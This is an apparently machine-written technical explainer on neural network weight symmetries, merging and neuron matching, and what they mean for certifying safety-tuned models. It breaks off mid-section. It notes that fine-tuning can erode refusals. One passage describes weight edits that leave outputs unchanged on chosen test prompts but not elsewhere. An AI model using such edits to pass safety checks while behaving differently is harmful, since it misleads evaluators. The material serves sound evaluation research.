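# Neural network weight symmetries and what they imply for interpreting and merging aligned models

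## Weights, functions and the question of when two models are the same

A weight symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, that leaves its output the same for every possible input. The simplest example is swapping two of the network's internal units along with their incoming and outgoing connections. The network behaves exactly as before, but its weight file now differs in many positions. Large networks have an enormous number of these equivalent versions. This doesn't matter to people who only run the model, but it does matter when they draw conclusions from the weights themselves, for example that two models are the same or that a safety test of one also covers the other.

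### Weights and where they come from

A neural network consists of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Current language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which is also a stack of layers with weights.

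Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of data. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and works through the data in random order, so two runs of the same training recipe end with different weights.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on a very large body of general data and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Safety tuning is fine-tuning that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests or follow stated values. One common method rewards outputs that human raters prefer and penalises those they dislike. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint. A base model, its safety-tuned version and a hobbyist's later variant of that version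 are three checkpoints of one family.

### Two neurons that trade places

Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The weights into the two neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1, so the network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is 3, the first neuron gives 3, the second gives 0, and the output is 3. If x is −3, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 3, and the second neuron's output weight of −1 makes the output −3. The network returns x for every x.

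Swapping the two neurons, each with its own two weights, gives the output −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is the same sum with its terms reordered. But the swap changes the sign of all four weights, so averaging each with its old value gives zero.

| Network | Weights into the neurons | Weights out of the neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B (A with its neurons swapped) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
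| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two perfect copies of one function have averaged into a network that ignores its input.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen noted in 1990 that swapping any two neurons of a hidden layer, together with their weights, does not change what the network does. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) calls his paper the pioneering work on the subject. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the counts for separate layers multiply. For a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of equivalent orderings at about 10^3498, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Only the random seed determines which of these versions a training run ends on. Other symmetries rescale neurons or, in transformers, rotate whole sets of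 coordinates.

The two-neuron network is an extreme case, since averaging two random orderings of a large network does not give exactly zero. But Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that blends of two reordered copies of a single trained network still tend to have a much higher loss than either copy. Separately trained networks have the same problem, in addition to any real differences between them. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, writes that naive averaging of such models destroys what they have learned.

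### Four meanings of "the same model"

A and B are the same model in one sense and clearly different in another. "The same model" can mean at least four things, and evidence that two models are the same in one sense is often weak evidence that they are the same in the others.

Calling two models the same may mean that they give the same outputs. Strictly, this is a claim about every possible input, and nobody can test every input to a language model. Evaluators can only check agreement on a sample, which can mislead. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that networks with more capacity than they need can behave alike on the training data and very differently elsewhere. Two models with identical scores on a set of harmful requests may still respond differently to a request in another language.

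A stronger claim is that the models arrive at their outputs by the same internal mechanism. This can fail even when the outputs agree everywhere. Add biases to the small network so that it computes

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1.

For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is z, so this expression is (x + 1) − 1, which is x again. But the first neuron now switches on at x = −1 instead of x = 0. An input of −0.5 activates the second neuron in the original network and the first neuron in the new one. A researcher who describes each network by what its neurons respond to would write two different descriptions, even though the networks give the same output for every input.

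Next there is the claim that two models have the same weights up to a symmetry: some reordering or other allowed change turns one set of weights into the other. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the field, give the strict definition. Write f(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and g·θ for the weights after the change g. Then g is a symmetry if

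f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x.

The words "all weights" do real work here. The trick with the biases keeps the output the same only because the two neurons in the example happen to mirror each other. Apply it to arbitrary weights and the function changes, so it is not a symmetry, whereas a swap of neurons is safe from any starting point. (Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser kinds of symmetry, which preserve only the loss, or the outputs on part of the data. Those give no guarantee about inputs outside that data.)

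If two checkpoints differ only by a reordering, they agree on every input and their neurons do the same jobs under different numbers, so an evaluation of one also applies to the other. Whether equal outputs also imply equal weights depends on the type of network. For networks built on tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved that complete knowledge of the outputs fixes the number and size of the layers and all the weights, "aside from technicalities". Reorderings must be among the technicalities, since they don't change the outputs. The theorem requires exact knowledge of the output on every input, which no evaluator will have. The ReLU example shows that inferring equal weights from equal outputs can fail outright for other networks.

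Finally, "the same model" may mean that two checkpoints have the same origin, in that both descend from one earlier checkpoint, their shared ancestor. A base model and its safety-tuned version have the same origin but behave differently by design. Unintended differences are also common. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's refusals, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model's initial alignment does not necessarily survive custom fine-tuning. Checkpoints with the same origin can also share more or less of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for a number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. Copies split at step zero share only their random starting weights, while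 copies split later also share some training.

### The straight line between two checkpoints

To see how such copies relate, Frankle and colleagues looked at the networks that lie between them, and this has become the standard way to compare two sets of weights. Let A and B now stand for the weights of any two checkpoints with the same layout. Weight averaging makes a new checkpoint in which every weight is the mean of the two corresponding weights. More generally, for any number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture

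(1 − λ)A + λB

is a point on the straight line from A to B. At λ = 0 it is A, at λ = 1 it is B, and at λ = ½ it is the plain average.

On the line from the two-neuron network to its swapped copy, B, the weights into the neurons at position λ are 1 − 2λ and −(1 − 2λ), and so are the weights out of them. The network at that position therefore computes (1 − 2λ)²x. Its output shrinks to x/4 a quarter of the way along and to 0 halfway, then returns to x at B.

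The loss barrier puts a number on this dip in performance. With L for the loss, it is

barrier(A, B) = the maximum, over λ from 0 to 1, of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)].

The expression in square brackets is the loss one would see if it simply changed at a steady rate from one end to the other. The barrier is the largest rise above that. In the example, suppose the task is to return x and the loss is the average squared error. Both ends have a loss of 0, the loss on the line is 16λ²(1 − λ)² times the average of x², and the barrier is its value at the midpoint, the average of x². That is the loss of a network which has learned nothing. Swap B's neurons back before averaging and the barrier vanishes, because A and B then coincide. The search for such a reordering is matching. (Many papers, *BUMP* (2026) among them, call two networks "aligned" once their neurons correspond. This has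 nothing to do with alignment in the sense of a model's values and behaviour.)

Two trained checkpoints are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. How close it must be is a matter of convention. Frankle and colleagues measured error, the share of wrong answers, at 30 evenly spaced points on the line and accepted a rise of less than 2%. Entezari and colleagues found that the value at the midpoint approximated the maximum well enough, so they reported only the midpoint.

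The definition also varies slightly between papers. Entezari and colleagues proposed the formula above, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses it too. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the mean of the two endpoint errors at every λ, and Ainsworth and colleagues, Crisostomi and *BUMP* do the same with losses, for endpoints whose losses are about equal. The two versions agree when the endpoint losses are exactly equal, but can give different results otherwise. Suppose A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 0.6, and the loss rises linearly from A to B. The interpolated version gives a barrier of 0, while the version with the mean gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though there is no bump along the line. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) instead requires the error to stay nearly constant along the line, a test this pair would also fail.

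For safety-tuned models, the endpoint losses are normally unequal. On a set of harmful requests where refusal is the right answer, a safety-tuned model should have a far lower loss than its base model, so the interpolated version of the barrier is the sensible one to use. But a merged model can still be much worse than the better endpoint when this barrier is zero. In the example with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the average of the two models has zero barrier but twice the loss of the better one.

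### Who compares weights, and who can

Merging combines several models into one by arithmetic on their weights. Crisostomi estimates that it directly produced roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard for language models run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Crisostomi also describes Git-Theta, a version control tool for weights, which lets developers record changes to a checkpoint, inspect the differences between two versions and merge them, as programmers do with code. For A and B in the two-neuron example, a list of differences would correctly show that every weight had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the model still behaves as it did.

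Certification raises the same difficulty. A safety evaluation examines one checkpoint, and somebody has to decide which other checkpoints the result covers. The result fully covers a reordered copy, but it may not cover a fine-tuned descendant, even one whose weights are numerically much closer to the original's than the reordered copy's are.

Some researchers hope to audit models by having another AI read the weights directly. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, named the game that a small network had been trained to play from the network's weights alone. In follow-up experiments in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the model recovered real structure, but it read the outer layers closely and only sampled the middle ones, and several of its claims failed when the researchers checked them. An auditor of this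 kind should reach the same verdict on a network and its reordered copy, so reordering is an easy way to test the auditor.

All of this requires access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can only send inputs to a closed model and receive outputs. They can compare those outputs on a sample of inputs, but they have no weights to match or average. The methods therefore apply to open-weight models, and to closed ones inside the laboratories that hold them. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

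## Which changes to the weights leave a network's outputs unchanged

### Reordering neurons

Swapping two neurons is the simplest permutation symmetry, and matrices let us write every other reordering in the same way. A network with one hidden layer computes

W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here x is the input vector, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and φ is the fixed function, such as ReLU, that every neuron applies to its sum. Row i of W₁ holds the weights into neuron i, and column i of W₂ holds the weights out of it. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries, and multiplying the result by the transpose Pᵀ restores the original order, so PᵀP is the identity matrix.

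Now replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since φ treats every entry alike, reordering before φ gives the same result as reordering after it: φ(Pz) = Pφ(z). The new network therefore computes

W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The argument works for any φ that all neurons in the layer share, so nearly every network has this symmetry. A deeper network has a separate choice of P for each hidden layer. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orders, about 10^1166.5, so three such layers together have about 10^3499.6, roughly 40 times the 10^3498 that Ainsworth and colleagues give.

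### Rescaling neurons

Unlike permutations, which are discrete, some symmetries change the weights continuously. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

A single neuron with incoming weight w, outgoing weight v and no bias computes wv·x when w and x are positive, so its slope is wv. The settings (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a slope of 1, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives a slope of 3.025. Averaging roughly triples the output here, whereas it wiped out the function in the earlier example of two swapped copies. In general, the average of (1, 1) and (c, 1/c) has slope (2 + c + 1/c)/4, which is above 1 for every positive c except 1 and grows without limit as c does.

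Whether a neuron's weights can be rescaled or change sign without affecting the network's outputs depends on the activation function φ. Zhao and colleagues' survey lists only a sign change for tanh, which works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, allows neither rescaling nor sign changes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a feed-forward layer with GELU has only permutation symmetry.

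Many recent language models use a gated feed-forward layer known as SwiGLU. In the notation used here, the formula that Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, give for it is

W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Each hidden neuron now has two rows of incoming weights, g in W_gate and u in W_up, and one column d of outgoing weights. Its contribution to the output is

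d · SiLU(g·x) · (u·x).

The neuron's output is linear in u, so multiplying u by c and dividing d by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged for any nonzero c, positive or negative. If c = −1, averaging the original weights with the rescaled ones gives u = 0 and d = 0, which removes the neuron from the averaged model. Rescaling g doesn't work the same way, because SiLU(cz) is not a fixed multiple of SiLU(z) and no later weight can undo the change. Permuting the neurons also preserves the outputs, if the same reordering applies to the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down.

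Bento and Seabra show that rotating the hidden layer does not preserve the network's outputs. A rotation mixes entries, while SiLU and the product ⊙ both work on one entry at a time. Each feed-forward layer of LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 11,008 neurons, and therefore 11,008 free scale factors and 11,008! possible neuron orders.

### Maps inside an attention head

The other main component of a transformer is the attention layer, which moves information between tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. It consists of several heads, each with four weight matrices. A head computes a query W_Q x_m from the vector x_m of token m, and a key W_K x_n and a value W_V x_n from the vector x_n of each token n. The dot product of the query and key is a score for how much token n should contribute to the head's output for token m. The softmax function turns these scores into positive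 weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and W_O maps the average to the head's output. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

Sums do not depend on order, so reordering the heads, each with its four matrices, is a symmetry. There is much more freedom inside each head. The score is

(W_Q x_m)ᵀ(W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_n,

so the query and key matrices matter only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Take any invertible matrix U, and replace W_Q with UW_Q and W_K with (Uᵀ)⁻¹W_K. The product becomes W_Qᵀ Uᵀ (Uᵀ)⁻¹ W_K, which is W_Qᵀ W_K again. The same trick works for values and outputs. Averaging with fixed weights is linear, so only the product W_O W_V matters, and any invertible V can turn W_V into VW_V and W_O into W_O V⁻¹. In a head of size 1, U is a single number and the symmetry reduces to the rescaling of one neuron.

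For a head of size 128, U and V each have 128 × 128 = 16,384 free entries. In a layer of width E with H heads of size E/H, the free entries across all heads amount to 1/(2H) of the number of attention weights, according to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026). With eight heads, that is one sixteenth.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the result of a softmax unchanged, which creates some smaller symmetries. A bias on the keys adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, so in a plain attention layer of this kind it can take any value without affecting the output. Morrow confirmed in small training runs that the gradient of the key bias is numerically zero. Language models also end in a softmax over the possible next tokens, so adding the same vector to every row of the final output matrix leaves the predicted probabilities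 unchanged.

### Rotary positions, shared keys and normalised queries

The plain formula for the scores contains no information about word order. The original transformer added a position signal to the input vectors. That leaves the symmetries of the attention layer as they are, since it only shifts what goes in. Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the 128 coordinates of a query or key into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a plane. It turns the vector in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each plane. If R_n is the combined turn for position n, the score becomes

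(R_m W_Q x_m)ᵀ(R_n W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(n−m) W_K x_n.

The two weight matrices are now separated by a rotation R that depends on the distance between the tokens. For U to cancel, Uᵀ R (Uᵀ)⁻¹ must equal R for every distance, so U must commute with all these rotations. The planes rotate at different speeds, so U cannot mix them. Within a plane, the only linear maps that commute with the rotations are themselves rotations combined with uniform scaling. Each can be written as a 2 × 2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), where a and b are not both zero. This leaves two free parameters for each of the 64 planes, or 128 instead of 16,384. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, and Morrow both derive this reduction.

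The value-output pair keeps all 16,384 dimensions of its symmetry, because RoPE applies no rotation between W_V and W_O. Two heads with RoPE are therefore easier to compare on the query-key side, where plane 5 of one head can only correspond to plane 5 of the other, than on the value side, where the coordinates remain arbitrary. The key bias is also no longer redundant, because its effect on the attention score now varies with the distance between query and key.

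Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, so all heads in a group must use the same U and the same V. Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. Without RoPE, sharing would cut a layer's query-key freedom from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072. With RoPE, only 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions remain. Morrow's formula gives this number, although the paper's worked figure for the model is 131,072, which leaves out RoPE. Sharing also reduces the number of possible head orders in a layer from about 10^89 for 64 independent heads to about 10^41, because query heads can swap only within their group, though whole groups can also swap.

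Some models also normalise every query and key to a fixed length before taking the dot product, so U must preserve lengths. With RoPE, this rules out stretching individual planes and leaves only the 64 angles free. The learned gains that usually follow the normalisation restrict U further. If the two coordinates of a plane have different gains, the only rotation of that plane still allowed is generally a half-turn. However, W_Q can now be multiplied by any positive number without a compensating change to W_K. The value-output pair is again unaffected.

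### Rotating the residual stream

The symmetries so far stay within one layer or one pair of matrices. A transformer also has one that runs through the whole model. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Before each read, the model normalises this vector, most often with RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x),

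where rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry and γ is a vector of learned gains.

The gains γ have to be removed first. Multiplying by γ is the same as multiplying by the diagonal matrix diag(γ), and the next step is always multiplication by another matrix W, such as W_Q or W_up. Replacing each such W with W·diag(γ) and setting all gains to 1 therefore leaves the function unchanged. Models that use one matrix for both token embedding and final output need two separate copies after this step, because only the output copy includes the final gains.

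What remains of RMSNorm divides a vector by a multiple of its length. Let S be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which SᵀS is the identity. S preserves length, so RMSNorm(Sx) = S·RMSNorm(x). Now change every matrix that touches the residual stream:

- matrices that read from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up and the final output matrix) go from W to WSᵀ;
- matrices that write to it (the token embeddings, W_O and W_down) go from W to SW.

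Each token then starts at Sx instead of x. A reading matrix computes WSᵀS·RMSNorm(x) = W·RMSNorm(x), so everything inside the layer is unchanged. The layer writes SWh instead of Wh, and the sum Sx + SWh = S(x + Wh) is the old residual stream, rotated. The final output matrix cancels the rotation. Theus and colleagues credit this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues (2024). All layers must share the same S because each adds its output to the same residual stream. For a residual stream of width 4,096, S has about 8.4 million free dimensions (4,096 × 4,095 / 2).

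LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use, first subtracts the mean of the entries, so rotating a vector before LayerNorm can give a different result from rotating it after. For example, one rotation takes (3, 4) to (5, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1). Applying LayerNorm first gives (−1, 1), which the same rotation takes to (0.2, 1.4). Only rotations that keep the mean of every vector are safe. These are the ones that leave the vector of all ones in place, as *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) notes. Theus and colleagues instead rewrite the model, moving the subtraction of the mean into the matrices that write to the residual stream and the gains into those that read from it. This turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and allows every rotation.

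Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested how much these conditions matter in a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. A shared rotation left the predictions of the RMSNorm version essentially unchanged and shifted those of the LayerNorm version very slightly. Giving each matrix its own rotation shifted the predictions significantly. The LayerNorm shift under a shared rotation may be larger in trained models, since gains normally start at 1 and become unequal during training.

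### Whether the list is complete

These symmetries show that certain pairs of checkpoints are equivalent. Concluding that two checkpoints are *not* equivalent also requires knowing that no other symmetries exist. Theorems prove this for a single attention layer.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves the theorem for attention without RoPE. Suppose two layers give identical outputs for every input sequence, all their matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O have full rank (here equal to the head size), and no two heads of the same layer share the same product W_Qᵀ W_K. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads of one layer and applying invertible maps U and V turns it into the other. Tran and colleagues prove the counterpart for RoPE, in which U must be one of the scaled turns. Their theorem also requires full rank, but instead of distinct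 products, it requires that the matrices producing the scores are nonzero at every distance and that any two heads have different matrices at one or more distances.

The assumptions exclude cases where additional changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged. If W_V is zero, the head contributes nothing, so its queries and keys can be anything. If two heads have the same scores, only the sum of their products W_O W_V matters, so weight can move from one head to the other. Randomly chosen weights avoid both cases with probability 1, but a head pruned to zero falls into the first. Wang and Wang (2026) prove a similar result for standard attention in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, under a rank condition and a condition on how freely inputs can control each head's attention.

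Results for ordinary networks depend on φ. For tanh networks, reorderings and sign changes are the only symmetries under known conditions, and they account for the "technicalities" in Fefferman and Markel's theorem. ReLU networks are harder to analyze. With one hidden layer, reordering and positive scaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off at exactly the same inputs. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is an exception because both of its neurons switch at x = 0, which is why shifting both switching points to −1 could leave its output unchanged. For some deeper designs, such as networks whose layers never get wider, mathematicians have proved that a set of weights with positive volume has no further symmetries, though that set can still be a small share of all possible weights. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues (2023), reported in the survey by Zhao and colleagues,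 hidden symmetries became rarer as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper.

The question is open for whole transformers. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* leaves the full symmetry group of even one block to future work, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete description across the layers of a deep model. Combining theorems about single layers is not enough, because one layer can undo a change made in another. For example, rotating the residual stream changes what each layer computes from its input but leaves the whole model's outputs unchanged. Finding a known symmetry that turns one language model into another therefore shows that the two are equivalent, but failing to find one does not rule out equivalence, since they may be related by a symmetry that nobody has described.

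### Symmetries that hold only nearly, or only on some inputs

Some useful changes preserve the function only approximately. For example, Theus and colleagues blend neurons with "soft" permutations, which are matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. This lets one neuron correspond to a mixture of several.

Other changes preserve the outputs exactly, but only on chosen inputs. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for a feed-forward layer with more than k neurons and k chosen input vectors. If k of the neurons have linearly independent outputs on those inputs, one can change the incoming weights of any other neuron freely. Solving a set of linear equations then gives new outgoing weights for the k neurons that exactly cancel the effect on the layer's output for the chosen inputs.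 On all other inputs, the output may differ.

They also trained a small network to find such changes in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They edited one of its feed-forward layers and measured the effect on a fixed text of 16 tokens. The model's output moved about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. The edit changed the selected weights by only 0.069%, but the recipe sets no limit on how much the first neuron can change. Two checkpoints could therefore agree on a fixed set of test prompts and differ elsewhere. The recipe needs more neurons than input vectors, so it stops working once the test set contains more tokens than the layer has neurons.

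Rounding the weights can make equivalent networks behave differently. Bento and Seabra learned rotations that make a model easier to compress. They built the value-output rotations into the weights and applied the feed-forward rotations while the model ran. At full precision, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity (lower is better) of 4.08 with or without the rotations. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, its perplexity was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. These numbers are rough because they come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens, but the gap is large. A safety test of one compressed checkpoint therefore does not automatically cover another, even if the two were equivalent before compression.

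### What training does to equivalent copies

Suppose two equivalent checkpoints go through the same further training, with the same data in the same order. Whether they stay equivalent depends on the symmetry and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Write the symmetry as a matrix g acting on the full list of weights θ. Since L(gθ) = L(θ), the chain rule gives

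∇L(gθ) = (gᵀ)⁻¹ ∇L(θ).

If g is orthogonal, (gᵀ)⁻¹ is g itself. The gradient then transforms in the same way as the weights, and a step from the transformed copy lands on the transformed version of the original's new position. Permutations and rotations are both orthogonal, so gradient descent preserves the equivalence. (For the residual stream, this assumes that the model no longer trains separate gains.)

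Rescaling is not orthogonal, so one gradient step can change two rescaled copies of the same neuron by different amounts. For the earlier neuron with slope wv, let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that slope. The gradient is vδ for w and wδ for v, so a large weight gives its partner a large gradient. Suppose the learning rate times δ is 0.01. One step moves the copy at (w, v) = (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.99), and its slope falls from 1 to about 0.98. The same step moves the copy at (10, 0.1) to (9.999, 0), and its slope falls from 1 to 0, so it no longer contributes to the output.

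Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. In an idealised form, it moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of the gradient. Reordering the weights reorders the steps in the same way, so permuted copies stay equivalent during training, but rotated copies can diverge. For example, the rotation that takes the gradient (3, 4) to (5, 0) takes the original copy's step from (1, 1) to (1.4, −0.2), but Adam's step for the rotated copy is (1, 0). Rescaled copies can also diverge. With steps of 0.01, the copy at (1, 1) again ends with a slope of 0.98, while the one at (10, 0.1) ends with a slope of 0.90.

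Weight decay multiplies all weights by the same factor, slightly below 1, at every step. On its own it preserves every symmetry in the table below, because shrinking a transformed copy gives the same weights as transforming a shrunken one. With a factor of 0.99, the copies at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a slope of 0.9801 after one step. However, the sum of squared weights, the penalty that weight decay lowers, starts at 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). Reordering and rotation leave that sum unchanged.

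| Symmetry | Gradient descent preserves equivalence | Adam preserves it | Weight decay alone preserves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotating the residual stream | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rescaling neurons | No | No | Yes |
| General invertible maps inside a head | No | No | Yes |

An evaluation that carries over to an equivalent copy of a network does not cover that copy after fine-tuning, unless the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons or the optimiser happens to respect the symmetry.

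Optimiser designers have begun to use this dependence. Gong and colleagues choose a rotation before each step so that the step lowers the loss faster. On models with up to 8 billion active parameters, they report training 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficient as with AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. They propose symmetry as the explanation, but this has not been established. By default their method gives each matrix its own rotation, and rotating matrices independently is not an exact symmetry of the model.

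The optimiser also affects how far training moves the weights in directions that don't change the function. For the single neuron, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps w² − v² constant. This value stays at 0 for the copy that starts at (1, 1) and at 99.99 for the one that starts at (10, 0.1), so such training can't turn either copy into the other. In an attention head without RoPE, the matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ stays constant in the same way.

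Morrow tracked its size while training a small GPT-style model on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps. It stayed steady under gradient descent and shrank slowly when weight decay was added. Under AdamW it changed markedly, and a larger share of the update lay in directions that leave the scores unchanged to first order than under gradient descent. In some heads that share came close to 1/(2H), which is the fraction of all directions that leave the scores unchanged in this way. Morrow then reset the queries and keys to an equivalent, balanced form every 200 steps, and the training loss was the same as without the resets. The experiment used one tiny model without RoPE. Adding RoPE would remove most of this freedom from queries and keys but none from values and outputs. If larger models behave similarly, some of the weight difference between a checkpoint and its fine-tuned descendant has no effect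 on the model's outputs.

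## How the neurons of two models are matched

Matching is a search through the equivalent versions of model B for the one closest to model A. Different methods use different measures of closeness, so they need different amounts of data and computing time.

### Pairing neurons as an assignment problem

Suppose A has a layer of two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same layer of B has neurons with weights (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). Score each possible pair by its dot product:

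| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A's neuron 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Swapping B's neurons gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the swap is the better match. It also reduces the squared distance between the two sets of weights from 2.9 to 0.1. A higher total always means a smaller distance, because reordering B's neurons doesn't change the lengths of their weight vectors. After the swap, averaging the models gives neurons (0.9, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.95), which resemble A's. Without the swap, the averages are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.4, 0.6), which respond to much the same inputs as each other.

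For a layer of n neurons, the table has n rows and n columns, and the task is to choose one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as high as possible. This is called the linear assignment problem. Taking the highest score first can miss the best total. If the rows are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1), taking the 0.9 forces the 0.1 and gives 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. Trying all n! pairings would take far too long for a real layer, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows as n³.

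### Matching by activations

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. Run both models on the same inputs and record the output of every neuron in a layer. Let Z_A and Z_B be the resulting tables, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The method looks for the permutation matrix P that minimises

‖Z_A − P Z_B‖²,

the sum of squared differences between paired neurons. As in the small example, this is the same as maximising a total score, and the score table is now Z_A Z_Bᵀ.

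Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering the neurons in layer 1 of B, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output of any neuron in layer 2. One run of the Hungarian algorithm per layer therefore gives the exact optimum. Ainsworth and colleagues note that one pass over the training data is enough to collect the activations, and that part of the data may suffice.

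*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) uses an older version of the method that scores pairs of neurons by the correlation of their activations. Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor changes its activations but not its correlations, so this score is unaffected by the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the two scores worked equally well.

The result depends on the inputs. In the two-neuron example, the single input (1, 1) makes all four neurons output 1, so every pair scores 1 and the two pairings tie. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) together reproduce the table above and break the tie. The same problem can affect safety-tuned models. If the matching data contain only ordinary prompts, a ReLU neuron that fires only on harmful requests outputs 0 on all of them. It then scores 0 with every possible partner, so its match is arbitrary.

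### Matching by weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings all its weights closest to A's. Write A₁, A₂, A₃ and B₁, B₂, B₃ for the weight matrices of two networks with two hidden layers, and ⟨X, Y⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Leaving out biases, the method maximises

⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃P₂ᵀ⟩

over the permutations P₁ and P₂ of the two hidden layers.

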